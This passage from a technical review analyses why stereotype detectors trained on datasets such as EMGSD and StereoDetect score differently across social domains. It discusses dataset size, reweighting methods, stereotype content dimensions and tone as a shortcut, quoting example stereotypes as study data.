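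Wu and colleagues credit intersectionality, the idea that stereotypes about different social categories interact, so learning about one helps with the others. To distinguish this from the previous mechanism, one could keep the gender sentences fixed and add 10,000 sentences on profession in one run and 10,000 on nationality in another. If the profession sentences improve gender detection much more, overlap in content matters, but if both help equally, the detector is probably learning patterns particular to the dataset.

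### Small domains that score high

The number of sentences in a domain does not determine its score in EMGSD. LGBTQ+ has 3,264 sentences, about half as many as gender and a sixth as many as profession, yet it scores highest of the three. Adding the other domains to the training data also barely improves its score. ALBERT-V2 scored 0.973 on the LGBTQ+ sentences after training on them alone and 0.974 after training on all of EMGSD.

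*HEARTS* reports that ALBERT-V2 trained only on MGSD, which has no LGBTQ+ domain, still scored 0.747 on the LGBTQ+ sentences. The detector trained on all of EMGSD, including about 5,000 gender sentences, scored 0.654 on gender. LGBTQ+ sentences were therefore easier to classify without any training examples of their own than gender sentences were with thousands, possibly because of how people and language models wrote them. The LGBTQ+ domain is small but concentrated, covering nine identities with an average of 121 sets of three each, more than twice as many as StereoSet has per gender term. That concentration cannot explain the score of a model that was not trained on the domain.

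The nationality sentences from SeeGULL also suggest that a detector can score well with few examples. ALBERT-V2 trained on only about 1,660 of them and scored 0.884 on the rest, even though the most common nationality, Cameroonian, has only about 35 sets. Within MGSD, the detector trained only on religion had a third as many sentences as the one trained only on gender, but matched its score.

The detector achieved its perfect score for sexual orientation on StereoDetect with only about 190 training stereotypes from that domain, out of 1,242. Shejole and Bhattacharyya suggest that domains may need more data if their stereotypes concern many kinds of trait, so they do not attribute the differences between domains to the number of examples alone. Their detector also correctly labelled "Asians are good at math" as a stereotype, although its training data had no sentences about Asians as a group,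 so some of a detector's social knowledge evidently comes from pretraining.

*Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a more extreme case, from a tool that simulates conversations with people with Down syndrome. Wu, Wang and colleagues wrote 30 seed sentences, had GPT-4 expand them into 500 more, and added these to gender, profession and neutral sentences from MGSD. Down syndrome stereotypes were by far the smallest class, with 34 test sentences compared with 218 for gender stereotypes. The combined detector's F1 was 99% for Down syndrome stereotypes, while its recall for gender stereotypes was only moderate. With 34 test sentences, one mistake is enough to bring F1 down to 99%. The test sentences may also closely resemble the training sentences, since most of them probably come from the same 30 seeds.

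### Weights, resampling and other remedies

The papers on MGSD, EMGSD and StereoDetect do not report results for any of the methods below, so it is unknown how much these methods would narrow the gaps between domains. However, each method's formula shows which kind of imbalance it addresses.

If the only problem is the shift from label frequencies, developers can correct it without retraining. They subtract ln(n_k/N) from the score of each label k, where n_k is the number of training sentences with that label and N is the total. In the 900 to 100 example, this removes the 2.2-logit shift. If they know what share of sentences will have each label in use, they then add the logarithm of that share to the label's score.

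**Class weights** make the same correction during training. The loss for each sentence is multiplied by

w_k = N / (K × n_k)

where K is the number of labels. In the example, the weights are 1,000/(2 × 900) = 0.56 for non-stereotypes and 1,000/(2 × 100) = 5 for stereotypes. Each label then contributes equally to the total loss. The ratio of the weights is nine, which cancels the ln 9. The resulting probabilities suit a world in which half of all sentences are stereotypes, so a developer who applies the detector to ordinary text, where stereotypes are rarer, should expect too many false alarms.

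The same formula can balance domains instead of labels, with K as the number of domains. **Resampling** has a similar effect by changing how often training uses each sentence. Oversampling repeats sentences from small domains, which makes it easier for the network to memorise them. Undersampling drops sentences from large domains, and cutting every EMGSD domain to the size of the race domain would discard about 95% of the dataset. A common compromise is to sample sentences from each domain in proportion to the square root of its size.

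| Domain | Share of EMGSD | Weight that balances domains | Share with square-root sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 44.8% | 0.37 | 31.8% |
| Profession | 33.9% | 0.49 | 27.6% |
| Gender | 11.0% | 1.5 | 15.7% |
| LGBTQ+ | 5.7% | 2.9 | 11.3% |
| Religion | 3.6% | 4.6 | 9.0% |
| Race | 0.9% | 18.5 | 4.5% |

Balancing the domains by size would give an LGBTQ+ sentence almost twice the weight of a gender sentence, although the detector is already nearly perfect on LGBTQ+ and does worst on gender. It would also multiply the influence of about 400 training sentences on race, most of them stereotypes, which could teach the detector to treat any mention of race as a sign of a stereotype. Balancing every combination of domain and label would avoid that problem, but each of the 75 or so neutral race sentences would count as much as 114 neutral sentences on nationality, so a few wrong labels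 among them could seriously harm the detector's training.

Two other methods look at difficulty instead of counts. **Focal loss** reduces the influence of sentences that the detector already gets right:

loss = −(1 − p)^γ × ln p

Here p is the probability of the correct label, and γ is a number the developer chooses, often 2. With γ = 2, the loss falls from 0.105 to 0.001 at p = 0.9, but only from 2.30 to 1.87 at p = 0.1. A badly misjudged sentence then has about 1,770 times the loss of an easy one, compared with 22 times under ordinary cross-entropy.

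**Worst-group training** minimises the average loss of the domain where that loss is highest. Each domain g has a weight q_g. After every step, the program multiplies each weight by exp(η × L_g), where L_g is the domain's current loss and η controls how fast the weights change, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Suppose the weights start equal, η is 1, and the losses stay at 0.6 for gender, 0.5 for profession and 0.1 for LGBTQ+. After ten steps, gender has 73% of the weight, profession 27% and LGBTQ+ less than 1%.

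On EMGSD, worst-group training would probably favour gender, the domain that most needs improvement. But both methods rely on hard sentences being worth learning. If gender has a high loss because many of its labels are wrong, both methods will train the detector to reproduce those errors, and worst-group training will do so to the detriment of other domains. A large network can also memorise its training sentences until the loss is close to zero in every domain, which leaves little difference in loss for either method to use. Developers therefore need to stop training early or limit how much the weights can change, and to test the detector on held-out sentences from each domain.

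### Learning curves at equal size

The decisive test of the size explanation is to train on the same number of sentences from every domain and see whether the gaps remain. Repeating this at several sizes gives each domain a learning curve, which usually follows a formula such as

error(n) = a + b × n^(−c)

where n is the number of training sentences and a is the error that would remain however much similar data one added. If c is 0.5, for example, four times as much data halves the rest of the error.

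EMGSD is large enough for this test in every domain except race. With a fifth of the data set aside for testing, about 520 sets of three remain for religion, 870 for LGBTQ+ and 1,600 for gender. Researchers could train on 65, 130, 260 and 520 sets per domain, then use larger samples in the domains that have more. They should keep each set of three together, use the same test sentences at every size, and give every detector the same number of weight updates, so that detectors trained on fewer sets are not also trained for less time. They should also repeat the training several times at each size, with different random samples.

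Domains also need equal numbers of target groups, because 500 sets about 40 groups are a different task from 500 sets about nine. For example, current data allow nine groups with 40 sets each, or 1,080 sentences per domain. Researchers could then vary the number of groups and the number of sets per group separately.

If the curves for gender and profession match at equal sizes, the difference in the domains' sizes explains the gap in their scores. If gender scores lower at every size, something other than size makes it harder. More data could still help in that case if the gender curve is still rising at 1,600 sets, but if it has levelled off, collecting more sentences of the same kind would waste money.

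## Groups stereotyped on several kinds of trait

If gender stereotypes remain hard to detect even with as much training data as other domains have, the reason may be the range of traits they cover. Shejole and Bhattacharyya suggest that in StereoDetect, gender stereotypes involve many kinds of trait, such as warmth, intelligence or physical strength, and that some of the domain's target groups, such as grandfathers, also bring in age. Schoolgirls and schoolboys, two more of the domain's eight groups, also imply an age. Stereotypes about sexual orientation mostly just disparage the group, so a detector would have less to learn.

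Shejole and Bhattacharyya see a similar difficulty in the profession domain. StereoSet has sentences that call software developers "smart" and others that call them "dorky little weaklings", so a detector has to learn that cleverness fits the stereotype and strength does not. They offer this as a "plausible explanation" for the differences between domains but did not test it.

### Psychological models of stereotype content

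The best-known account of trait dimensions is the stereotype content model, which the psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues published in 2002. It holds that people who meet an unfamiliar group first judge whether its members mean well (warmth), then whether they can act on their intentions (competence). A group can be high or low on each, which gives four combinations. *Computational Modeling of Stereotype Content in Text* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2022) gives American examples of all four. People tend to see the middle class as warm and competent, homeless people as neither, grandparents as warm but not competent, and rich businesspeople as competent but cold.

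Most groups are stereotyped as either warm but less competent or competent but less warm, according to *Stereotypes of Social Groups in Mainland China*. A detector therefore cannot rely on whether a sentence sounds positive or negative. For example, "Grandfathers are kind" and "Grandfathers are feeble" both fit the stereotype of grandfathers.

The agency-beliefs-communion model, which Koch and colleagues proposed in 2016, adds a dimension that runs from conservative to progressive beliefs. Agency is close to competence and status, and communion is close to warmth. Accounts differ on how many of the model's dimensions are independent. Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever (2025), in *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing*, present beliefs as a third dimension alongside the original two, whereas Shejole and Bhattacharyya describe agency and beliefs as the main dimensions, from which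 communion emerges. Davani, Pérez-Urbina and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations*, quote a description that puts religious and conservative groups at one end of the beliefs dimension, and artists, scientists and LGBTQ groups at the other. If LGBTQ groups share a position on this dimension, a detector can transfer what it learns about one of them to the rest.

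Other psychologists let people describe groups in their own words and then sort the answers. Using this approach, Nicolas and colleagues (2022) found dimensions beyond warmth and competence, including health and appearance. *As warm as competent, really?* examines stereotypes in the context of autism. Participants wrote 2,399 characteristics, and a program matched them to two facets of warmth (friendliness and morality) and two of competence (ability and assertiveness). About 36% matched none of the four, which gives an idea of how much warmth and competence can miss, although the program may not have recognised some of the words.

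A stereotype can be both positive and negative within a single dimension. Caldera and Mosso (2026), in *Spontaneous stereotypes*, asked 245 young Italians for the words people most commonly use about Southern Italians. The answers portrayed Southern Italians as more sociable but less moral, and also as less capable and assertive. Sociability and morality are both part of warmth, so averaging them into a single warmth score would obscure most of the difference between them.

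### Placing words and sentences on the dimensions

Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021), in *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes*, estimated the warmth and competence of words from a pretrained model's word vectors. They averaged the vectors of words such as "friendly" and "sincere", then subtracted the average for words such as "cold" and "dishonest" to get a direction that runs from cold to warm. They built a competence direction in the same way and used the two to calculate a position for any other word. On 3,159 test words, this method picked the correct end of the dimension about 85% of the time for warmth and 86% for competence.

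They then averaged the words that StereoSet's crowdworkers had written about each of 24 groups. For 67% of the groups, the average was in the quadrant that psychological surveys predict. The 2022 method, which works on whole sentences, placed 82% of 22 groups correctly, compared with 45% for a method that looks up individual words in a dictionary.

These vectors come from ordinary pretraining, without stereotype labels, so a detector probably encodes fairly well what kind of trait each word names before fine-tuning begins. It still has to learn to connect traits to groups, which neither method does because both leave out the group's name.

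Sentences that mention two traits are harder to judge. In tests on simple invented sentences, the 2022 method judged one dimension correctly 98% of the time when the sentence contained one trait. When the sentence contained a warmth trait and a competence trait, it judged both correctly only 84% of the time. Two independent judgements, each 98% accurate, would both be correct about 96% of the time, so the traits seem to interfere with each other. However, the 84% figure varied a good deal between rounds of testing.

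The 2021 paper also shows that anti-stereotypes often concern a different trait from the stereotype. Of 895 word pairs that StereoSet's workers wrote, only 23% were direct antonyms. One worker described Hispanic people as "aggressive" and gave "hygienic" as the anti-stereotype. For football players, the most typical stereotype was "dumb", but the most typical anti-stereotype was "weak", not "smart". A detector that has only the information that people think football players are dumb cannot label "Football players are weak".

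### Why more dimensions are harder to learn

The simplest text classifier gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. If the total is above zero, it labels the sentence a stereotype. Suppose cleverness is stereotypical of developers but not of football players, and strength is stereotypical of football players but not of developers. Let D and F be the weights of the two groups, C and S the weights of "clever" and "strong", and b a constant that also covers the words all four sentences share. The classifier then has to meet four conditions:

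| Sentence | Correct label | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are clever. | Stereotype | b + D + C > 0 |
| Football players are strong. | Stereotype | b + F + S > 0 |
| Developers are strong. | Not a stereotype | b + D + S < 0 |
| Football players are clever. | Not a stereotype | b + F + C < 0 |

Adding the first two conditions gives 2b + D + F + C + S > 0. Adding the last two gives 2b + D + F + C + S < 0. These cannot both be true, so no choice of weights labels all four sentences correctly, and the best possible result is three out of four.

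StereoSet contains a real example of this, in which developers are stereotyped as weak and football players as dumb. Weakness is anti-stereotypical of football players, and according to Fraser and colleagues, "dumb" is the typical anti-stereotype for developers.

The contradiction needs only one dimension. "Developers are clever" and "Football players are dumb" are both stereotypes, and swapping the adjectives makes both anti-stereotypes, so intelligence alone produces the same four conditions. The contradiction arises because groups are stereotyped at opposite ends of a dimension. If every group in a domain were at the same end, the detector could ignore the group and rely on the trait's weight. Extra dimensions make the task harder by giving groups more ways to differ.

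A neural network can escape the contradiction because it can combine a group with a trait instead of just adding their weights. One way to write this is

score(group g, trait t) = sum over dimensions k of a(g, k) × x(t, k)

where a(g, k) is the group's stereotyped position on dimension k, and x(t, k) is the trait's position. Give developers +1 for intelligence and −1 for strength, and football players the reverse. "Clever" is +1 for intelligence and 0 for strength, and "strong" is 0 and +1. The scores for the four sentences in the table are then +1, +1, −1 and −1, which is correct.

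A detector that memorised every combination of G groups and T trait words would have to learn G × T facts. With 100 trait words, that is 800 facts for StereoDetect's 8 gender groups and 1,800 for its 18 professions. Under the formula, if pretraining has already supplied the positions of the traits, the detector needs to learn only G × K facts, where K is the number of dimensions. For the gender groups, that is 16 facts with two dimensions, 40 with five and 80 with ten.

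StereoDetect has roughly 1,000 training stereotypes for the 37 groups in gender, profession and race, or about 27 per group. If these were spread evenly across dimensions, a group would have about 13 examples per dimension with two dimensions, but only about five with five. Real stereotypes are spread unevenly. In *As warm as competent, really?*, 51% of the characteristics that matched exactly one facet concerned friendliness and 6% concerned morality. At that rate, 27 stereotypes would include fewer than two about morality.

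A detector also has to learn which dimensions matter for a group. *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* separates a group's position on a dimension from how representative that dimension is of the group's stereotype. For example, strength is central to the stereotype of furniture movers, whom StereoSet's workers called "strong" 18 times, but none of the words the workers wrote about psychologists concern strength. "Psychologists are strong" is therefore not clearly a stereotype or an anti-stereotype.

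This does not prove that more dimensions lower the score of a large detector. The contradiction rules out only classifiers that add up separate word weights. Gemma-2-9B can take combinations of words into account. It may also have learned many of the group positions in pretraining, in which case fine-tuning mainly has to teach it to use them.

### Does the explanation fit the scores?

StereoDetect has 18 professions and 8 gender groups, yet its detector scored higher on profession. If difficulty depended on the total number of positions to learn, one for each group on each dimension, gender would need more than 2.25 times as many dimensions as profession to be harder. The gap on StereoDetect could be due to chance, but EMGSD shows a much clearer gap in the same direction, and its StereoSet portion has three times as many target terms for profession as for gender.

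However, the number of sentences per group is about the same in both domains. The explanation could still hold if a typical gender group is stereotyped on more dimensions than a typical profession, or if gender groups differ more in which end of each dimension fits the stereotype.

Survey results give some support to the second possibility. For their 2022 test, Fraser and colleagues collected psychologists' findings on 22 groups, all of which StereoDetect also includes. The table shows how many groups in each domain are on the same side as the majority.

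| Domain | Groups with survey findings | Majority on competence | Majority on warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profession | 11 of 18 | 11 competent | 9 cold |
| Race | 4 of 11 | 3 not competent | 4 cold |
| Gender | 7 of 8 | 5 not competent | 5 warm |

All 11 professions count as competent, so a detector could treat any claim that they are competent as a stereotype. No such rule works for more than five of the seven gender groups on either dimension. Mothers, grandfathers and schoolchildren are on the opposite side from males and gentlemen. Of the three domains, gender has the least agreement and the lowest score.

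The table is weak evidence, though. Some of the survey labels are approximate, such as "housewife" for mothers, and Fraser and colleagues expected researchers to be warm in 2021 but placed them on the cold side in 2022. The table also omits seven of StereoDetect's professions, including bartenders, whom StereoSet's workers called "friendly", and butchers, whom they called "brutal". Warmth and competence don't cover strength and age, the two dimensions that Shejole and Bhattacharyya's examples depend on.

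StereoDetect's choice of groups may also make stereotypes about professions look easier to detect than they are. The dataset keeps chemists, physicists, mathematicians and engineers, who are stereotyped similarly, but omits StereoSet's football players, movers and plumbers. In the gender domain, stereotypes differ even between two terms for men. StereoSet's workers most often called males "strong" and "dominant", but gentlemen "polite" and "classy".

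Mixed stereotypes may be less of a problem in ordinary text. Fraser and colleagues also analysed Twitter posts about women, feminists, mothers, Black women and white women, and found relatively few clusters of posts that portrayed their subjects as warm but not competent, or competent but not warm. They suggest that their clustering method could partly explain this. Another possible reason is that a single sentence shows only part of a person's view of a group.

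The claim about age is the easiest to check. Researchers could count the detector's errors separately for grandfathers, schoolboys and schoolgirls without retraining it. If age makes gender stereotypes hard to detect, these three groups should have a higher error rate than the other five.

An experiment could test whether stereotypes are harder to detect when they span several kinds of trait. Researchers could train one detector on 200 gender sentences about warmth, and another on 200 sentences about the same groups, with 50 each on warmth, competence, strength and age. They would then test each detector on new sentences with the same mix of traits as its training data. If the second scored lower, they could increase its training set to 800 sentences, 200 for each kind of trait. If it then caught up, the problem would be too few examples of each kind. If it did not, some kinds may be harder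 to judge, or learning several kinds at once may interfere with detecting each one. Training a separate detector on each of the other three kinds would distinguish these two explanations.

### Measuring how many dimensions a domain has

To compare domains, annotators can assign the trait in each stereotype to a category, such as warmth, competence, physical ability, age, appearance, health, wealth or beliefs. If p_k is the share of stereotypes in category k, the entropy of the shares is

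H = −sum over categories k of p_k × log₂ p_k

Entropy (H) is zero if all the stereotypes fall into one category, and it rises as they spread out. The quantity 2^H is easier to interpret because it is the effective number of dimensions. With four categories, it is 4 if all are equally common and closer to 1 if one is dominant.

As a small example, take the words for nurses and football players that Fraser and colleagues kept in their analysis. "Caring", "compassionate", "supportive", "patient", "kind" and "aggressive" go under warmth. "Hardworking", "dedicated", "dumb", "stupid" and "talented" go under competence, and "strong", "tough" and "fast" under physical ability. Counting repeated words each time they occur gives:

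| Category | Nurses | Football players | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Competence | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Physical ability | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 14 | 18 | 32 |
| Entropy H | 0.59 | 1.39 | 1.55 |
| Effective dimensions 2^H | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

For nurses, the calculation is −(12/14) × log₂(12/14) − (2/14) × log₂(2/14) = 0.59. The average entropy of the two groups, weighted by their numbers of words, is 1.04, which measures how varied a typical group's stereotypes are. The remaining 0.50 of the combined 1.55 comes from the groups having different mixes of traits. The distinction matters because a domain could have a high combined entropy even if each group were stereotyped on only one kind of trait, for example if nurses were described only as caring and movers only as strong.

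Entropy does not show which end of a dimension a group is on, so annotators should also mark each trait as high or low. Researchers can then calculate the share of groups in each category that are on the majority side, as in the table of survey findings. If the argument about word weights is right, stereotypes should be hardest to detect in domains where entropy is high and this share is low.

Several choices can distort the comparison:

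- **Categories.** Splitting competence into ability and assertiveness raises the entropy, so every domain needs the same list. A large "other" category would hide dimensions.
- **Sample size.** Small samples tend to miss rare categories, which makes entropy too low. It is best to draw the same number of groups from each domain, and the same number of stereotypes per group.
- **Filtering.** Fraser and colleagues dropped words far from a group's average in order to focus on its most common stereotype. For grandfathers, this kept "old", which occurred eight times, but removed "wise", which occurred four times. Entropy calculated after such a filter will be too low.
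- **Overlap between dimensions.** *Extracting the Evaluations of Stereotypes* reports that ratings of competence, morality and sociability may share a general factor, the rater's overall opinion of the group. If the groups that score high on one dimension also score high on another, the two count as separate categories but give a detector little extra to learn.

Terms that combine two social categories need a further annotation. The framework of Davani and colleagues describes a stereotype by its target group, the attribute, the association between them, the people who hold the belief and the context. It also records the target group's social category and whether the group combines several categories. Annotators using it could file grandfathers under both gender and age, and researchers could compare them with groups defined by gender alone.

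Researchers could use these annotations to test the explanation across StereoDetect's 48 groups instead of its five domains. The test set has only about eight stereotypes per group, but cross-validation would give a prediction for all 1,784 stereotypes, or about 37 per group. It does this by training several detectors and holding out a different part of the data each time. If the explanation is right, the detectors should make more errors on groups with higher entropy, even among groups in the same domain with similar numbers of training sentences.

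## Positive and negative stereotypes

Shejole and Bhattacharyya suggest that their detector was perfect on sexual orientation partly because the tone of a sentence gives away its label in that domain. The stereotypes disparage LGBTQ+ people and the anti-stereotypes praise them, so a detector can separate the two without any information about what people believe about the group. In other domains, many stereotypes are compliments and many anti-stereotypes are insults, so polarity (whether a statement is favourable or unfavourable) is a less reliable guide to the label.

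### How often polarity gives the right label

Suppose a domain has equal numbers of stereotypes and anti-stereotypes. Let q be the share of stereotypes that are unfavourable and r the share of anti-stereotypes that are favourable. A program that calls every unfavourable sentence a stereotype and every favourable one an anti-stereotype is right about a share q of the first half and a share r of the second:

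accuracy = (q + r) / 2

If q = r = 1, the program is always right, even if it never reads the group's name. If q = r = 0.6, it is right 60% of the time, only ten percentage points better than tossing a coin.

Labelling unfavourable statements as stereotypes and favourable ones as anti-stereotypes works only if the two groups differ in tone. Suppose the groups are the same size. If 90% of the statements in each are unfavourable, a program using this rule is right half the time. If only 20% of stereotypes are unfavourable and only 20% of anti-stereotypes are favourable, the program is right 20% of the time, but a detector can learn the opposite rule and be right 80% of the time.

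A detector can also learn a separate rule for each group. If every stereotype about mothers were favourable and every stereotype about males unfavourable, with the anti-stereotypes reversed, the formula would give 50% for the two groups together. A detector that combined polarity with the group's name could still label every sentence correctly. Polarity would then work like a single trait dimension, and the detector would only have to learn each group's position on it.

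### Built-in polarity in StereoDetect

Shejole and Bhattacharyya used GPT-4o to write StereoDetect's anti-stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people because WinoQueer has none. In their prompt, they described the input as harmful stereotypes and asked for sentences that "completely reverse the negative tone" with "affirming and positive perspectives". In the prompt's example, "LGBTQ+ people are often confused and lost in life" becomes a statement that they are resilient, confident and strong in their authentic selves.

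Three annotators then checked whether each new sentence was affirming, generalised about the group and meant the opposite of the original. Shejole and Bhattacharyya kept sentences that at least two annotators approved. The annotators agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). But the check reinforced the pattern, because an unfavourable anti-stereotype would have failed it. So r is close to 1 by design, and q is probably close to 1 too, since WinoQueer was designed to measure anti-queer bias.

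This procedure also changes what the label means. An anti-stereotype should go against what society expects, but it need not be the opposite of the stereotype. But for LGBTQ+ people, the procedure tested for opposite meaning and a positive tone, and did not check whether Americans would find the statement surprising. Many Americans may well think of LGBTQ+ people as resilient. The perfect score shows that the detector can distinguish disparaging statements from affirming ones in this domain, but it is much weaker evidence that the detector can identify which beliefs about LGBTQ+ people are widespread.

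### Compliments that are stereotypes

In StereoDetect's other domains, both labels include favourable and unfavourable sentences:

| | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | Mothers are caring. Japanese workers are smart. Commanders are sharp. | Muslims are violent. Males think that they own everything. |
| Anti-stereotype | Muslims are peaceful. Politicians are polite. Hispanics are rich. | Gentlemen are dumb. Japanese workers are dumb. Researchers are careless. |

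The generated sentences about sexual orientation leave the bottom-right cell almost empty, and the top-left cell probably has few entries.

In 1996, Peter Glick and Susan Fiske distinguished hostile sexism, in which people resent women as seeking power over men, from benevolent sexism, in which people idealise women as pure and caring but in need of men's protection. They found that people who endorse one tend to endorse the other, so someone can believe both that women are warm and that they should not be in charge. A detector may therefore encounter kind sentences about women that are just as stereotypical as hostile ones, and matching anti-stereotypes that are insults. The words that Nadeem and colleagues found most characteristic of StereoSet's gender sentences include "polite" and "studious", but also "bossy", "naggy" and "uncare" (the base form of "uncaring").

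Stereotypes about Muslims are less mixed. The word "terrorist" appears in 20% of StereoSet's stereotypes about them, and other hateful terms appear in 43% of examples.

StereoSet's instructions may have influenced how positive or negative its sentences are. StereoSet told crowdworkers that stereotypes can be positive or negative, but asked them for anti-stereotypes that "combat" stereotypes. In the example for two-sentence items, African Americans dropped out of college in the stereotype and graduated with top honours in the anti-stereotype. The example for one-sentence items was milder, describing Christians as "conservative" or "accepting".

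### A sentiment-only baseline for StereoSet

Nadeem and colleagues measured how well sentiment alone distinguishes stereotypes from anti-stereotypes in StereoSet, although they were studying language models, not detectors. They fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then used it to pick the more negative sentence from each pair of stereotype and anti-stereotype. The table shows how often it picked the stereotype. Random guessing would give 50%. StereoDetect draws on StereoSet's development set, which contains a quarter of the target terms, while the test set contains the rest.

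| Domain | Development, two sentences | Development, one sentence | Test, two sentences | Test, one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 58.8% | 42.0% | 57.6% | 47.2% |
| Profession | 65.2% | 45.3% | 61.3% | 43.4% |
| Religion | 68.8% | 50.6% | 71.5% | 57.2% |
| Race | 70.5% | 70.1% | 70.3% | 69.2% |

These percentages are roughly comparable with the formula above. If a program guesses at random whenever both sentences in a pair have the same polarity, its accuracy is also (q + r)/2. The film-review classifier instead picks the sentence with the stronger negative tone, so it uses slightly more information.

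For race, the more negative sentence is the stereotype about 70% of the time in both formats. For gender, it is the stereotype in just under 60% of two-sentence items and fewer than half of one-sentence items, so these opposing tendencies largely cancel out when the formats are combined. Profession shows a similar reversal. Detectors trained on MGSD or EMGSD could learn a separate rule for each format, since the formats differ in length. StereoDetect rewrites both formats as single claims about a group, which makes it harder for detectors to learn separate rules.

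A simple model shows how much this could matter. Call a sentence "agreeing" if its polarity points to the right label and "conflicting" if it points to the wrong one. The share of agreeing sentences is A = (q + r)/2. If a detector's accuracy is a on agreeing sentences and c on conflicting ones, its accuracy in the domain is

accuracy = A × a + (1 − A) × c

Suppose that a = 1 and c = 0.7 in every domain, so that the detector understands all groups equally well. We can estimate A by averaging the two formats in the development set, and we can assume that A = 1 for sexual orientation.

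| Domain | Estimated A | Accuracy in the model | StereoDetect F1, stereotypes | StereoDetect F1, anti-stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.859 | 0.842 |
| Profession | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.882 | 0.874 |
| Religion | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Race | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.915 | 0.908 |
| Sexual orientation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The model's predictions are close to the real scores in every domain except religion, which has very few test sentences. Polarity could therefore produce gaps of the observed size even if the detector had learned about each group equally well. But the fit is not strong evidence that polarity caused the gaps, because a and c were chosen to match the highest and lowest scores, which leaves only three domains to test the model. Shejole and Bhattacharyya also discarded many StereoSet sentences, so the real values of A may differ from these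 estimates.

Polarity explains the scores on MGSD less well. Race has the strongest polarity and the highest score there, but religion scores lower than profession despite having stronger polarity. Religion has by far the fewest training sentences in MGSD, which could outweigh the benefit of its polarity.

### Do detectors actually use polarity?

A detector may not use every clue present in the data. The clearest evidence that text classifiers do confuse tone with content comes from hate-speech detection, a related task. In *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) tested five hate-speech detectors on posts GPT-3.5 wrote about seven groups. They used GPT-4o to identify the emotion in each post, then compared the detectors' accuracy on posts with positive and negative emotions.

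| Detector | Hateful, negative emotion (2,976 posts) | Not hateful, positive emotion (811 posts) | Not hateful, negative emotion (523 posts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| ToxDect-roberta | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Perspective API | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

HateBERT, a 2021 model, wrongly flagged about two thirds of the harmless posts that expressed negative emotions. Many such posts object to hate, so such a detector could silence the people it is meant to protect. Emotion may not be the only cause, since posts that denounce hate often repeat some of its vocabulary. Llama Guard 3, from 2024, did much better, and its larger version's results differed by only four points between harmless posts with positive and negative emotions. Better models can therefore largely overcome the reliance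 on tone, at least in this task.

The same detectors also found hate against gay people more reliably than hate against women, much as stereotype detectors do better on sexual orientation than on gender. Google's Perspective API caught 95% of hateful posts about gay people but only 62% of those about women. Polarity may contribute to this gap. Jin and colleagues scored the posts for warmth and competence. On average, hateful posts about women were the least cold of any group's, but they and the posts about disabled people attributed the least competence to their targets. Some of the posts about women combined very low competence with relatively high warmth, which resembles benevolent sexism.

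However, much of the difference comes from the groups' names. Jin and colleagues took 333 sentence templates, changed only the group, and found that all five detectors gave higher hate scores to sentences about gay people and lower ones to sentences about women. When they subtracted this bias from Perspective's scores, its recall rose to 78% for women and fell to 86% for gay people, shrinking the gap from 33 points to 8. A stereotype detector could be similarly biased by names, so a difference between domains does not by itself show that polarity caused it.

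### Errors on anti-stereotypes

Prompted models provide more direct evidence from stereotype detection. Without fine-tuning, the models that Shejole and Bhattacharyya tested did worse on anti-stereotypes than on stereotypes when given only definitions of the labels:

| Model | F1, stereotypes | F1, anti-stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 0.55 | 0.44 |
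| Gemma-2-9B, prompted | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Mistral-7B, prompted | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuned | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step did not help. Its F1 fell to 0.48 for stereotypes and 0.43 for anti-stereotypes.

Llama and Mistral often mistook anti-stereotypes for stereotypes or for neutral sentences about a group. Shejole and Bhattacharyya attribute this partly to the models treating sentences without openly negative words as neutral. Seven of the eight errors they print fit this explanation. The models labelled favourable or bland sentences, such as "Historians are athletic" and "Politicians are polite", as neutral, and unfavourable ones, such as "Males are weak and can't pick anything up", as stereotypes or bias. The exception is "Researchers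 are careless", which Mistral called neutral. The eight examples were chosen as illustrations, so they can't show how common the pattern is.

GPT-4o also confused anti-stereotypes with neutral sentences about a group, and stereotypes with bias. Shejole and Bhattacharyya point out that people find these distinctions difficult too. A model might call "Historians are athletic" neutral because it sounds pleasant, or because the prompt does not make clear when a general statement becomes an overgeneralisation.

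Fine-tuning removed the disadvantage on anti-stereotypes. Four of the six fine-tuned models did better on them than on stereotypes, so anti-stereotypes are not inherently harder for a detector trained on labelled examples.

The prompted models' results on EMGSD are harder to explain by a general reliance on tone. GPT-4o did worst on the LGBTQ+ sentences, although most stereotypes there are unfavourable. It may also have counted favourable generalisations as stereotypes, which count as errors under EMGSD's labels. Either way, the link between tone and label did not help a model that had not been trained on it, which suggests that detectors learn the link from the dataset during fine-tuning.

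### Does removing hateful sentences remove the clue?

The EMGSD results seem at first to count against polarity as an explanation. The detector did best on LGBTQ+ sentences, even though King and colleagues had removed the openly hateful ones. *HEARTS* explains that wording such as "I hate LGBTQ people because they are crazy" would give away the label. If polarity explained the high score, one might expect removing these sentences to have lowered it.

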